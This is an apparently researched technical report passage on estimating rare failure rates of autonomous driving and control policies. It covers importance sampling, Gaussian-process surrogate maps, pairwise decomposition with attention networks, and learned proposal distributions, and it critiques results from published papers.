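The method assumes that old and new agents fail from related starting conditions. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a failure probability that is the product of two factors, one for the start and one for the agent. If the old agent fails 100 times as often as the new one, its records contain 100 times as many failures that show which starts are difficult. An error in the agent's factor does no harm because it scales every value on the map equally, leaving the relative risks unchanged.

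Real updates rarely change the risk at every start by the same factor. Suppose an update to the policy in the braking example adds one unit to each starting gap. The three risks fall from 0.271, 0.028 and 0.001 to 0.028, 0.001 and 0. The proportions change, but the old map still ranks the starts correctly, so a search based on it would work. Now suppose the update also introduces a sensor fault that occurs only at the longest gap. The old map gives that start the lowest risk, so a tester who relies on it would probably miss the new failures.

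Corso and colleagues note that this approach works when an agent has learned its behaviour. Their junction policy follows fixed rules, so it has no weaker versions left over from training. A tester could perhaps make some by shrinking the policy's safety margins, but their crashes might not resemble those of the original.

If the predictor badly underestimates the risk at some starting conditions, the estimated failure rate will usually be too low. The 2018 paper argues that its predictor covered the failures well, since a neglected kind of failure would have received a huge weight and made the estimates vary widely. This is reasonable evidence for the common kinds. But the humanoid's reference rate of one fall per 110,000 episodes came from 20 million Monte Carlo episodes, which contain only about 180 falls (calculated here). A failure mode responsible for one fall in a thousand would probably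 not appear among them. As a safeguard, the paper suggests running Monte Carlo testing in parallel and using its estimate if it finds at least several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

### Bayesian safety validation

Uesato's team fitted their predictor once, before testing the finished controller. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) refit their map after every three tests and use it to choose the next three. They developed the method for aviation and applied it mainly to a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image during an automated landing.

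Their map, or surrogate model, is a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function that assumes nearby inputs tend to have similar outcomes. For every input, it predicts a probability of failure and gives an uncertainty that grows with distance from earlier tests. The runway detector returns only success or failure, so they fit the model to log-odds, which keeps the predicted probabilities between 0 and 1.

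Each round adds one test where the map is most uncertain, one near the predicted edge of a failure region, and one inside a predicted failure region. For the first two, the method initially favours common inputs and gradually drops this preference. It draws the third at random, with probability proportional to how common each input is, which approximates a draw from $q(s_0)$.

Moss and colleagues checked what each rule contributes on an artificial problem with two separate square failure regions. They gave every version 90 tests and repeated the experiment five times.

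| Rule for choosing tests (2023) | Share of tests that failed | Relative error in failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain point | 4% | 4% |
| Edge of a failure region | 41% | 94% |
| Inside a failure region | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

Looking only inside known failure regions finds the most failures but gives a poor estimate of their total probability. Testing only the edges does even worse, because it can use all its tests on one square. Exploration alone estimates the failure probability about as well as the full method, but it finds far fewer failures for an engineer to study.

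With 999 tests, the full method's error was below 1% on all three artificial problems. For the runway detector, the two inputs were the angle of descent and the distance to the runway. The method found 571 failures in 999 tests, compared with about six expected from Monte Carlo testing. The estimated failure probability was 0.0058 and settled after just over 400 tests. The detector's true failure probability is unknown, so the evidence for the method's accuracy comes from the artificial problems.

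To calculate the failure probability, Moss and colleagues evaluate the finished map on a 500 by 500 grid of inputs and add up the probabilities of those with a predicted risk of at least 50%. This suits a system that always does the same thing with the same input. In the braking example, however, no starting gap has a risk above 27%, so the estimate would be 0 instead of 0.1. For systems with random outcomes, they instead weight the results of the actual tests. They tried this on a navigation problem with one input, where about 9% of their tests failed, compared with 0.041% under Monte Carlo testing.

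The number of inputs is the main limit. Two inputs need 250,000 grid points. Four inputs, such as the positions and speeds of two cars at a junction, would need 62.5 billion, although the paper points to other sampling methods for such cases. Fitting a Gaussian process also takes time proportional to the cube of the number of tests. The paper suggests adding inputs such as weather and time of day, but its real-world test used only two inputs.

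### Maps over recorded driving

Early maps for driving had just as few variables. *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis* (2022) describes an encounter by the distance between two vehicles and how fast it changes, and does not address problems with many variables.

Two years later, in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues at Waymo (2024) used recordings of real traffic as starting conditions. They took 44,911 recorded stretches of driving and summarised each as a list of numbers. A simulator can begin from the recorded situation and let the driving software take over. Common situations appear in many recordings, so the frequency of situations in the collection gives $p(s_0)$.

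Their map is also a Gaussian process, but it predicts a safety score rather than success or failure, so one map works for several definitions of failure. If $r$ is the map's current probability that a recording leads to a failure, then $r(1-r)$ measures how uncertain that prediction is, from 0 when the outcome is certain to 0.25 at even odds. The method next runs the test expected to reduce the average of $r(1-r)$ over all recordings the most per unit of compute. This favours recordings that resemble many others but differ from those already tested. The method can also choose simulators that need less compute, for example ones where other road users don't react, and it estimates how well their results predict those of the full simulator. Sinha and colleagues reported finding ten times as many issues as either Monte Carlo testing or importance sampling. The variance of their failure-rate estimates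 was a fifteenth of that from Monte Carlo testing and a sixth of that from importance sampling.

By 2026, researchers were working with larger test budgets and more complex scenario descriptions. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a motion planner on scenarios described by 384 numbers. The Waymo method's performance declined at 170 tests, which they attributed to the Gaussian process. Their own method can use any kind of predictor. It groups the scenarios already tested into clusters and prioritizes candidates far from every cluster or between two of them. Among these, it tests those with high predicted risk. Across four tasks in driving and robotics, it found up to twice as many failures as the alternatives.

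One of these tasks, which tested how well software detects vehicles in road images, showed the same trade-off as the runway work. Without the preference for unfamiliar scenarios, the share of tests that revealed a failure rose from 24% to 30% or more, but the failures were less varied. Parashar and colleagues aim to find many different failures, not to estimate a failure rate, so the failures they collect won't be distributed according to $q(s_0)$.

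Mei and colleagues also built a predictor that works for a changing policy. It combines a description of the scenario with a "behavioural fingerprint", a set of features extracted from the current policy, to predict whether that policy will succeed. They use the predictions to pick training scenarios that match the policy's current ability. The complete system, which also generates solvable scenarios, needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than the method they compared it with. That is good evidence that the system helps training, but predictions that are useful for choosing training scenarios may still be too inaccurate for estimating how often a policy crashes.

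Generative models can sample failures without a map of starting conditions. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), for example, trains one to produce sensor errors that cause collisions at a junction where the vehicles' starting positions and speeds vary.

### Regions with no observed failure

Backward-computed and fitted maps differ most where no test has failed. Suppose a tester runs 100 ordinary rollouts from each of the three gaps in the braking example. About 27 will crash from a gap of 1 and about 3 from a gap of 2. From a gap of 3, there is a 90% chance that none will. The backward calculation still gives the exact crash probability of 0.001 for that gap, since it doesn't rely on observed crashes.

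A fitted map has to fill in the missing value by assumption. Treating each gap separately gives a risk of zero. Extending the trend in the log-odds from the first two gaps gives about 0.002 (calculated here from the exact values for those gaps), which is quite close to the true value. But the same trend gives a positive risk at a gap of 4, where three brakings cannot cause a crash.

The designers of a fitted map can also choose what it returns far from any data. The humanoid predictor of Uesato and colleagues compares each pose with the 32 most similar ones from training, and when none is close, its estimate moves towards 50%. The Gaussian process of Moss and colleagues also defaults to 50%. This default is sensible because it directs tests to unfamiliar starts, but the 50% is not a finding about the policy.

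A zero therefore has a different meaning on each kind of map. On an exact backward-computed map, it means that no sequence of the listed disturbances leads from that start to a crash. On a fitted map, a near-zero value usually means that similar starts passed their tests. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on describing scenarios in a way that makes similarity meaningful. Two recordings can have nearly identical descriptions and still differ in a detail that causes a crash.

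The backward calculation can also miss dangers, such as those caused by disturbances left out of the model or those that fall between grid points. It becomes impractical even for scenes much simpler than a recorded city street, where a fitted map can still be useful.

How much a fitted map misses depends on how the failures are spread. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* contrasts a perception error that can occur in many types of scenario with a rare failure confined to one type. Tests almost anywhere can reveal the perception error. If the rare failure affects one start in a thousand, 170 randomly chosen starts have an 84% chance of missing it (calculated here). Choosing tests by predicted risk improves the chance of finding it only if neighbouring starts show some sign of the danger.

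## Scenes with several vehicles

The grid that works for two cars is useless for a slightly busier junction. With 900 combinations per vehicle, the turning car and four others have $900^5$, or about $5.9 \times 10^{14}$, joint states. At eight bytes per value, the failure probabilities would fill 4.7 million gigabytes. Computing them would be harder still. Four cars with seven disturbances each have $7^4 = 2{,}401$ joint disturbances, so the tester would need about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ single simulation steps. At a million steps per second, those would take about 45,000 years. (These figures are calculated here.)

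### Splitting the scene into pairs

In 2020, Corso and colleagues avoided the joint grid by splitting the scene into four smaller ones, each with the turning car and one other car. Each pair has 810,000 grid points, for a total of 3.24 million. At the same assumed speed, simulating one step for every grid point and disturbance would take about 23 seconds. A sixth car would add 810,000 points to that total but would multiply the joint grid by 900.

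The calculation yields four functions, $v_i(s^{(i)})$, where $s^{(i)}$ is the part of the state that describes the turning car and car $i$. Each gives the probability that the two cars collide if there is no other traffic.

*Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (Bouton, Julian and colleagues, 2018) had used a similar split to help a car avoid several pedestrians. Bouton and colleagues computed the value of each driving action as though the car had only one pedestrian to avoid, then combined the values by adding them or by taking the lowest. Adding the values treats the pedestrians as independent. Taking the lowest makes the car respond to the pedestrian it is most likely to hit. The equivalent for failure probabilities is to take the highest. Neither rule is reliable, because each value assumes the car can ignore the other pedestrians, so they trained a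 neural network to add a correction. The corrected policy outperformed one trained on the full scene without the split.

### The attention network

Corso and colleagues used a learned weighted average to combine their pairwise estimates. They adapted a network design from *Attend, Adapt and Transfer* by Rajendran, Khapra and colleagues (2015), which lets a learner reuse solutions to earlier tasks. In that paper's example, a tennis player learns backhand shots from one expert and forehand shots from another, but has to practise drop shots alone because both experts play them badly. The design is meant to avoid negative transfer, in which old knowledge makes learning a new task slower or worse.

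For the junction, the estimated failure probability is

$$\tilde v(s) = w_0(s)\,v_{\text{base}}(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i(s)\,v_i(s^{(i)}).$$

The four pairwise functions stay fixed. The base network, $v_{\text{base}}$, learns the failure probability of the full scene from scratch. A separate attention network takes the state as input and outputs the five weights. Its last layer is a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Because the weights depend on the state, the estimate can rely on one car's pairwise value while that car approaches and on another's a second later.

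Both networks are tiny by current standards. The base network has two hidden layers of 32 units, and the attention network has one such layer. If they read four variables for each of the five cars, they have about 2,600 parameters in total (calculated here).

The base network's output lies strictly between 0 and 1 and its weight is never 0, so the estimate stays above 0 even when all four pairwise values are 0. This avoids the wrong zeros that a grid can produce when used alone.

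### Training on weighted rollouts

In each training iteration, the tester runs rollouts of the full five-car scene, drawing disturbances from the proposal policy with $\tilde v$ in place of $v$. The program then gives every visited state a return, which is a one-sample estimate of that state's failure probability, and adjusts both networks to reduce the mean squared difference between $\tilde v$ and the returns. As the estimates improve, the rollouts contain more crashes to learn from.

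Each return includes an importance weight for the rest of the rollout. For a state $s_j$ in a rollout of $N$ steps, the return should be

$$G(s_j) = \mathbb{1}\{s_N \in E\}\prod_{t=j+1}^{N} \frac{p(x_t \mid s_{t-1})}{\pi(x_t \mid s_{t-1})}.$$

Its average over many rollouts from $s_j$ is $v(s_j)$. The product starts at $j+1$ because $x_{j+1}$ is the first disturbance after $s_j$. The formula in the 2020 paper starts at $j$, so it also includes the disturbance that led to $s_j$. The survey of testing methods by Corso and colleagues uses the same starting index as the 2020 paper.

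The braking example, which starts with a gap of 2 and three steps left, shows the error. Under the exact proposal policy, the car ahead brakes at the first step with probability 0.679 and, if it does, at the second with probability 0.526. If it brakes at both, the correct return from the state after the first braking is $0.1/0.526 = 0.19$, which is that state's true failure probability. The printed formula also multiplies by $0.1/0.679$ and gives 0.028, the failure probability of the starting state. If the car ahead doesn't brake at the first step, the correct return is 0.01, but the printed formula again gives 0.028. Training on these returns would pull the estimates for the two states towards the same value, although failure is 19 times as likely from one as from the other. The mistake may be only in the printed formula, since a program that made it would have trouble steering towards crashes.

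Even with the right index, squared error is a poor measure for rare events. Estimating 0.01 where the true value is 0.001 adds about 0.00008 to the error, while estimating 0.6 where the true value is 0.5 adds 0.01. Training therefore concentrates on states near a crash. But the sampler depends on ratios between values, so a tenfold error early in a run can stop it from setting up the crash. The pairwise estimates help because they can distinguish 0.001 from 0.01 before training starts.

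An untrained base network can hide those differences at first. Suppose it outputs 0.5 everywhere and all five weights are 0.2, so it adds 0.1 to every estimate. If a speedup raises one car's pairwise risk from 0.005 to 0.5 and the other three risks are 0, the combined estimate rises only from 0.101 to 0.2. The sampler then favours the speedup by a factor of 2 instead of 100. Training should correct this quickly, because most returns are close to 0. Corso and colleagues don't report the initial settings or the number of training rollouts.

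### Combining pairwise risks

Suppose each of the four other cars would independently collide with the turning car with probability 0.1. The turning car avoids all four with probability $0.9^4 = 0.656$, so the joint risk is 0.344. Any weighted average of the four individual risks is 0.1, so the base network's output has to raise the estimate to 0.344. If the base network had half the total weight, it would have to output 0.588.

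This shortfall harms the sampler less than the estimate itself, because an error that scales the values of all possible next states by the same factor cancels out. Suppose four cars each have a risk of 0.1, and a speedup raises one car's risk to 0.5. The joint risk rises from 0.344 to 0.636, a factor of 1.85. The average with equal weights rises by a similar factor of 2, from 0.1 to 0.2. The highest of the four risks rises by a factor of 5, so a sampler that used the maximum would choose the speedup too often.

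When all four risks are small and independent, the joint risk is nearly their sum. Their equal-weight average would then be a good guide for generating crashes, but it would put the failure rate at about a quarter of its true value.

Real traffic doesn't satisfy the independence assumption. In the 2020 two-car scene, Monte Carlo testing gave a failure rate of 0.008. Four independent risks of that size would give 0.032, but the measured rate with four other cars was 0.0011, about 29 times lower (calculated here). The comparison is rough because the two scenes had different starting conditions. Still, a lower rate makes sense, because a car waiting for one vehicle can't pull out in front of another. In such states every pairwise value may be too high. An average of these values can't fall below the lowest one, so the base network must also be able to lower the estimate.

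Adding a correction, as Bouton and colleagues did, can raise or lower the estimate without changing any weights. The survey by Corso and colleagues describes this approach for safety testing, with the correction added to a mean, maximum or minimum. Its drawback is that the corrected value, unlike a weighted average of probabilities, can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

### Crashes that need two other cars

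The split works less well for crashes that depend on how the other cars affect each other. Suppose two cars approach the junction one behind the other, and the leading car slows down to turn off, forcing the second car to slow down too. The turning car uses the second car's current speed to predict that it will arrive late, and pulls out. Once the leading car has left the road, the second car accelerates back towards its desired speed and hits the turning car.

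Neither pairwise function can predict this sequence from the start, because the scene with only the second car has nothing ahead to make it slow down, and the scene with only the leading car has no second car to hit. The pairwise value for the second car becomes useful once that car has slowed, because the function covers states in which it is moving slowly near the junction. Before that, the value is too low, so the sampler does not favor slowing the leading car.

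The base network can learn about the danger only after a rollout contains such a crash. If the crash needs one medium slowdown at a particular step, Monte Carlo testing would produce it about once in 100 rollouts, or about once in 10,000 if it needs two such slowdowns. For these crashes, the method loses the advantage of working backward because it has to learn from complete rollouts.

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) targets cooperation between vehicles. The method finds the most influential vehicles in recorded background traffic, then changes their paths to restrict the tested car's room to manoeuvre and block its view. It aims to create dangerous scenes, not to estimate how often they would occur. In the 2020 junction scene, a blocked view couldn't cause a crash, because the policy under test reads the positions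 of all the other cars directly.

### One acting car per step

The pairwise split reduces the number of states but not the number of disturbances. With four cars and seven options for each, drawing from the proposal policy would mean trying $7^4 = 2{,}401$ joint disturbances at every step. Corso and colleagues allowed only one car at a time to depart from its expected driving. This leaves $4 \times 7 = 28$ options, or 25 distinct ones, since "no disturbance" has the same effect for every car.

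They acknowledge that the restriction simplifies the failures the method can find. It rules out simultaneous disturbances, but one car can still speed up one step (0.18 seconds) after another slows down. If four cars were disturbed independently, with the probabilities from the two-car scene, two or more would be disturbed together in only 0.3% of steps (calculated here). The restriction matters more for sustained actions. If a crash needs two cars to speed up for five steps each, they have to take turns, which takes 1.8 seconds instead of 0.9. By then the turning car may already have cleared the junction.

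Recent work still uses similar simplifications. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) selects one vehicle as the potential adversary and treats the rest as ordinary traffic. This is stricter than the 2020 limit, which let a different car act at every step.

### The five-vehicle experiment

In an uneventful run of the 2020 scene, the cars from the left and the second car from the right go straight, while the first car from the right turns into the side road. The car turning left waits for all four, then completes its turn. Corso and colleagues compared their method with the same three alternatives as before.

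| Sampling method (2020) | Share of rollouts that crashed | Mean log-likelihood of the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo testing | 0.0011 ± 0.0003 | −0.437 ± 0.069 |
| Uniform importance sampling | 0.033 ± 0.002 | −7.374 ± 0.079 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.0027 ± 0.0005 | −0.436 ± 0.041 |
| Pairwise grids with attention network | 0.222 ± 0.004 | −0.947 ± 0.145 |

The paper reports 1,000 rollouts for each crash rate, but the ± figures here fit about 10,000. With 10,000 rollouts, Monte Carlo testing would have found about 11 crashes. The new method produced crashes about 200 times as often, with a 95% interval of roughly 110 to 400 (calculated here).

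As with two cars, the claimed gain of one to two orders of magnitude over the importance sampling baselines holds only against the cross-entropy method, where the gain is a factor of 82. The gain over uniform importance sampling is a factor of 6.7, although the uniform sampler's crashes are again much less plausible.

The gain also shrinks if we count simulation steps instead of rollouts. The sampler has to try 28 options before each step, while the other three methods simulate only the option they draw. If the rollouts have similar lengths, the new method finds about 7 times as many crashes per simulated step as Monte Carlo testing, but only a quarter as many as uniform sampling (calculated here). Neither comparison includes the computation needed for training or for the pairwise grids. A tester who generates a few hundred crashes might not save enough computation to make up for this, but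 one who generates millions probably would.

The new method's crashes are again less plausible than those from Monte Carlo testing. The mean log-likelihoods differ by about three standard errors, if the ± figures are standard errors, as they appear to be in the two-car results. As in that scene, inaccurate values or a different mix of starting conditions could explain the difference. The uncertainty of 0.145 is seven times as large as for the two-car crashes, which suggests that some of the new crashes were quite likely and others very unlikely.

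We can't convert these log-likelihoods into frequencies of disturbances, as we could for two cars, because Corso and colleagues don't say what probabilities they assigned to the 28 options. We can't infer them from the two-car scene either. The seven disturbances in that scene have a mean log-probability of −5.27, and choosing one of four cars at random would lower this to −6.65, but the uniform sampler's figure is −7.374.

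In the illustrated crash, the last car from the left switches on its turn signal but continues straight through the junction. The turning car relies on the signal, starts its turn too early, and has collided by 3.42 seconds. This crash gives an engineer something to fix, since a human driver would normally wait to see whether the other car slowed down. But only one car has to misbehave, and the pairwise grid for that car could represent the same mistake, so the example doesn't show that the method finds crashes caused by interactions among the others.

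The experiment also doesn't show how much each part of the method contributes, because Corso and colleagues didn't test the pairwise estimates with a plain average, or the base network alone. Corso's 2021 thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, offers some evidence for splitting the problem into subproblems. It reports that combining separately solved subproblems worked better than learning from scratch, and it uses a grid world with several adversaries as a test case.

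Later work from the same laboratory moved away from grids. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) describe importance sampling with dynamic programming as limited to small, discrete state spaces. They instead train neural networks to output the distribution of disturbances for each state directly, without a table of failure probabilities.

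### Reusing values after a policy update

*Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses the attention network to reduce the work of retesting an updated policy. The network combines value functions from tests of earlier policies instead of pairwise estimates for different cars, and a new base network learns what has changed.

The adversary searches for the most likely failure, as in adaptive stress testing, so those value functions are not failure probabilities. This makes the results only indirect evidence about transferring $v(s)$.

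Corso and Kochenderfer distinguish a policy that gradually improves from a set of equally competent policies that behave differently. An improving policy keeps some of its old weaknesses, so parts of an old solution may apply directly. Policies that behave differently may fail for similar reasons but in different places, so averaging old values at the same state can be misleading. They therefore added learned linear transformations of the state and of the resulting values. In their example, a grid world is a mirror image of an earlier one, and the old solution works again if the program reflects the state and rotates the chosen moves.

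The braking example shows why this can help. If an updated policy can withstand one more braking than before from every gap, shifting the gap by one makes the old table correct for the new policy.

Corso and Kochenderfer ran four sets of tests in 2020. In two of them, an adversary tried to catch the agent under test in a grid world. The agent was either one of ten successive versions from its training or one of several agents with different goals and walls. The other two sets tested a car at a pedestrian crossing, driven by the intelligent driver model with an added blind spot. To imitate an improving policy, they shrank the blind spot from 30 to 6 degrees over ten versions. To compare different policies, they chose nine blind spots that required very different pedestrian behaviour.

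Reusing old solutions almost always gave the adversary a better start. But the simplest approach, retraining only the last layer of the previous network, usually stopped improving before it matched a network trained from scratch. The attention network did better on improving policies, matching training from scratch with up to half as many training steps in the grid world and, in some cases, less than a tenth as many at the crossing.

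The attention network was less reliable when the policies differed more. In the grid world with different goals and walls, the version without transformations needed more steps than training from scratch, which is the negative transfer the design was supposed to prevent. With the transformations, it needed up to 50% fewer steps than training from scratch. A tester who doesn't know how much an update has changed the policy therefore has good reason to include the transformations, since they do little harm when the old solutions still apply.

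These savings exclude the work of testing the earlier versions, which is reasonable because a company has to test each version anyway. Corso and Kochenderfer trained every earlier solution from scratch to keep the comparison simple. In regular use, however, each stored solution would itself be an attention network containing older ones, so the combined network would grow with every release. They suggest compressing it into an ordinary network before the next round of testing.

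## Estimating a failure rate with an imperfect value function

A failure rate read directly from approximate values can be badly wrong. In the braking example, the coarse grid gives 0.143 instead of 0.028. If the tester instead uses the grid only to generate crashes and then weights each one, errors in the grid increase the estimate's variance, but they bias it only if they stop the sampler from producing some of the possible crashes.

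### The weight of each crash

Let $\tilde v(s)$ be the stored value for state $s$, with $\tilde v = 1$ in every failure state and 0 in every safe end state. Applying the Bellman equation once to the stored values gives the backed-up value

$$b(s) = \sum_x p(x \mid s)\,\tilde v(s').$$

If the stored values were exact, $b(s)$ would equal $\tilde v(s)$. With approximate values the two differ, so the sampler has to divide by $b(s)$ to make its probabilities add up to 1:

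$$\tilde\pi(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\,\tilde v(s')}{b(s)}.$$

The importance weight is the product of $p/\tilde\pi$ over all steps, and each of these factors equals $b(s_{t-1})/\tilde v(s_t)$. The last denominator is 1 because the run ends in failure. Pairing each remaining denominator with the backed-up value of the same state gives

$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} \frac{b(s_{t-1})}{\tilde v(s_t)} = \tilde v(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{N-1}\frac{b(s_t)}{\tilde v(s_t)}.$$

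(This form of the weight is derived here from the proposal formula.) Each ratio in the product measures how far the stored values are from satisfying the Bellman equation at one state on the path. If the values are exact, every ratio is 1 and the weight is $v(s_0)$, as before.

The coarse grid for the braking example produces these results:

| Steps at which the car ahead brakes | Share of rollouts | Weight | Share × weight |
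|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.094 | 0.107 | 0.010 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.084 | 0.107 | 0.009 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.149 | 0.060 | 0.009 |

The last column adds up to 0.028, the true failure rate, although the grid's estimate is five times too high. The remaining 67% of rollouts end safely and count as 0. A tester would need about 230 of these rollouts for a 10% relative error, compared with about 3,500 with Monte Carlo testing.

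### Small errors over many steps

Because the weight is a product, small errors can compound. If the backed-up value exceeds the stored value by 5% at every step of a 40-step crash, the weight is $1.05^{40} \approx 7$ times what it would be without those errors. If the 5% errors are instead positive or negative at random, they largely cancel, and the weight typically changes by a factor of about 1.4. On a grid, errors in successive steps often have the same sign, because a car can spend several steps between the same grid points.

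A factor of 7 does little harm by itself. Suppose all rollouts crash, half the failure probability comes from crashes with accurate values, and the other half comes from crashes whose weights are 7 times as large. About 130 rollouts then give a 10% relative error. With a 20% discrepancy per step, the factor rises to about 1,500 and the number of rollouts to about 37,000, which is still far fewer than Monte Carlo testing needs when failures are very rare.

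But a tester who stops early may not notice the problem. In the example with 20% discrepancies, only one rollout in about 1,500 produces a crash of the underestimated kind. After 1,000 rollouts, there is a 50% chance that none has appeared. All the crashes seen so far then have the same weight, and the estimated failure rate is half the true one. (These figures are calculated here.)

### Crashes that the sampler cannot produce

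The extreme case of this problem is a stored value of 0 for a state from which failure is possible. Suppose the table for the braking example is exact except that it gives 0 instead of 0.01 for a gap of 2 with two steps left. The sampler then always makes the car ahead brake at the first step, because not braking leads to the state with the stored value of 0. Every rollout crashes with a weight of 0.019, so the estimate is 0.019 however many rollouts the tester runs, but the true rate is 0.028. The estimate has no scatter, which would also be true if the values were perfect.

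Replacing the 0 with $10^{-6}$ hardly helps. The estimate is correct on average again, but the missing kind of crash appears about once in 21,000 rollouts, so a tester who runs 1,000 rollouts has a 95% chance of getting 0.019.

One safeguard is defensive importance sampling, which draws some of the rollouts from the disturbance model itself and computes every weight from the mixture of the two samplers. If a tenth of the rollouts come from the disturbance model, no weight can exceed 10, and the sampler can produce every possible crash. This makes the estimate unbiased again, but not precise. In the example with the wrong zero, its variance is about three times that of Monte Carlo testing, because the missed crash appears only in the rollouts from the disturbance model, which are a tenth of the total.

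Values that are too high are much safer than values that are too low. If the stored value is at least as large as the backed-up value in every state before the end of a run, each ratio in the weight is at most 1, so no weight can exceed $\tilde v(s_0)$. Under the same condition, induction backward from the end states shows that no stored value is below the true failure probability, so no state that can lead to failure has a stored value of zero. (This argument is also derived in this report.) The coarse grid satisfies the condition in every state that its sampler visits, and its weights of 0.107 and 0.060 are below the bound of 0.143. A tester can compare the two values at every visited state with almost no extra computation, because the sampler has to compute $b(s)$ anyway. The check doesn't cover states the sampler never visits.

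### Learning a proposal from rollouts

In 2022, Corso and colleagues compared two algorithms that train neural networks on complete rollouts, for systems where a grid would be too large.

The policy-gradient algorithm has no value function. Its network takes the current state and outputs a probability distribution for the next disturbance, $q(x \mid s)$. Training brings the distribution of the resulting rollouts closer to the failure distribution $f$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log f(\tau) - \log q(\tau)$ over trajectories drawn from $f$. Only the second term depends on the network, so training amounts to giving failing trajectories the highest possible average log-probability. The tester can't sample from $f$, but can weight the failures in a batch of $n$ rollouts instead, and adjust the network to increase

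$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{\tau_i \text{ ends in failure}\}\;w(\tau_i)\sum_{t} \log q(x_{t,i} \mid s_{t-1,i}).$$

This is the cross-entropy method, with its gradual approach from near misses to real failures, but with a proposal that depends on the state.

The value-based algorithm is closer to dynamic programming. Its network estimates $Q(s,x)$, the probability of failure after disturbance $x$ in state $s$. If the step ends the run, the training target is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe ending. Otherwise the target is the network's average estimate for the next state, so information about failures spreads backward one step at a time, as it does on a grid. When only a few disturbances are possible, the sampler puts these estimates into the formula for the proposal policy. When disturbances vary continuously, a second network learns a bell curve that approximates that policy.

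Both algorithms can train several proposals at once. A bell curve has one peak, so it cannot favour a strong push to the left and a strong push to the right in the same state. With several proposals, the algorithm assigns each rollout to the proposal most likely to have produced it, and trains that proposal only on the rollouts assigned to it. The importance weight then compares the disturbance model with the average of all the proposals:

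$$w(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} q_k(\tau)}.$$

Averaging the proposals' probabilities prevents some very large weights. Suppose a crash has probability 0.01 under the disturbance model, 0.5 under one proposal and 0.0001 under another. If the second proposal produces the crash, dividing 0.01 by that proposal's probability alone gives a weight of 100, while dividing by the average of the two gives 0.04.

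### The pendulum test

In the test system, a simple controller balanced a pendulum upright while random torques pushed it. Each run lasted 20 steps of 0.05 seconds, and the pendulum could fall left or right. One version had five possible torques, and the two strongest each had a probability of 0.016 per step. In the other, the torque varied continuously. The failure rate was $2.53 \times 10^{-5}$ in the first version and $1.96 \times 10^{-5}$ in the second.

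Corso and colleagues gave each method 50,000 rollouts and repeated every experiment ten times. The table shows the average size of the error as a fraction of the true rate. The cross-entropy method in this comparison used the same disturbance distribution in every state.

| Method (2022) | Five torques: 1 proposal | 2 | 4 | Continuous torque: 1 proposal | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo testing | 0.99 | – | – | 1.03 | – | – |
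| Cross-entropy method | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Policy gradient | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Value-based | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Monte Carlo testing produces about one failure on average in 50,000 rollouts, so an error near 100% is unsurprising. The policy-gradient algorithm did best overall, and its lowest errors may be as small as this test can measure. The "true" rates are estimates from 5 million Monte Carlo rollouts, which produced roughly 130 and 100 failures, so they are uncertain by about 9% and 10% (calculated here). With five torques and four proposals, nearly all ten policy-gradient estimates were too high, and the average was 11% too high. If the "true" rate was estimated slightly too low, that could explain much of the difference.

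Policy gradient with a single proposal and continuous torque has an error of 0.51 in the table. Its estimates were 51% too low on average, with a standard deviation of only 2% of the true rate across the ten trials. Corso and colleagues explain that a single proposal tended to discover only one direction of falling. The two directions are equally likely, so the estimate came out at about half the true rate. A tester who repeated the test and got similar results would have been falsely confident in the estimate. With two proposals, each specialised in one direction, the error dropped to 0.10.

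Defensive sampling did not help on this problem. It increased the error in seven of the twelve comparisons and reduced it in three. The disturbance model almost never makes the pendulum fall, so the rollouts drawn from it contributed almost nothing to the estimate.

### Why the value-based algorithm did worse

Corso and colleagues attribute the value-based algorithm's larger errors partly to its two proposals not specialising. Each tried to cover both directions of falling, which made training less stable. The likely reason is the replay buffer, a store of past rollouts that the algorithm trains on.

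This can't be the whole explanation, because the value-based algorithm also did worse with one proposal and five torques, when there were no separate proposals to specialise. A single proposal over five torques can have two peaks, so it can favour strong pushes in both directions.

The small size of the values probably matters too. Near the upright position, the failure probability is around $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$, and training on squared error barely corrects mistakes in values that small, as with the attention network for five vehicles. Corso and colleagues saw a similar difficulty when they added a second network to the policy-gradient algorithm. This network predicted the average weighted outcome from each state, and they subtracted its prediction from the result of each rollout. Doing so usually makes training less noisy, but here it raised the error with five torques and one proposal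 from 0.22 to 0.88. They suggest that the network had trouble representing targets smaller than the failure rate. The value network has to learn numbers just as small, so it may have the same problem, although they did not test this.

A proposal network avoids such small numbers. Under the exact proposal policy, $\pi(x \mid s)/p(x \mid s)$ equals $v(s')/v(s)$, so the network only has to learn the factor by which the failure probability changes from one step to the next. If $v$ rises from $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ to 1 in 20 steps, it grows by an average factor of about 1.7 per step (calculated here), which is much easier to learn than the tiny probabilities.

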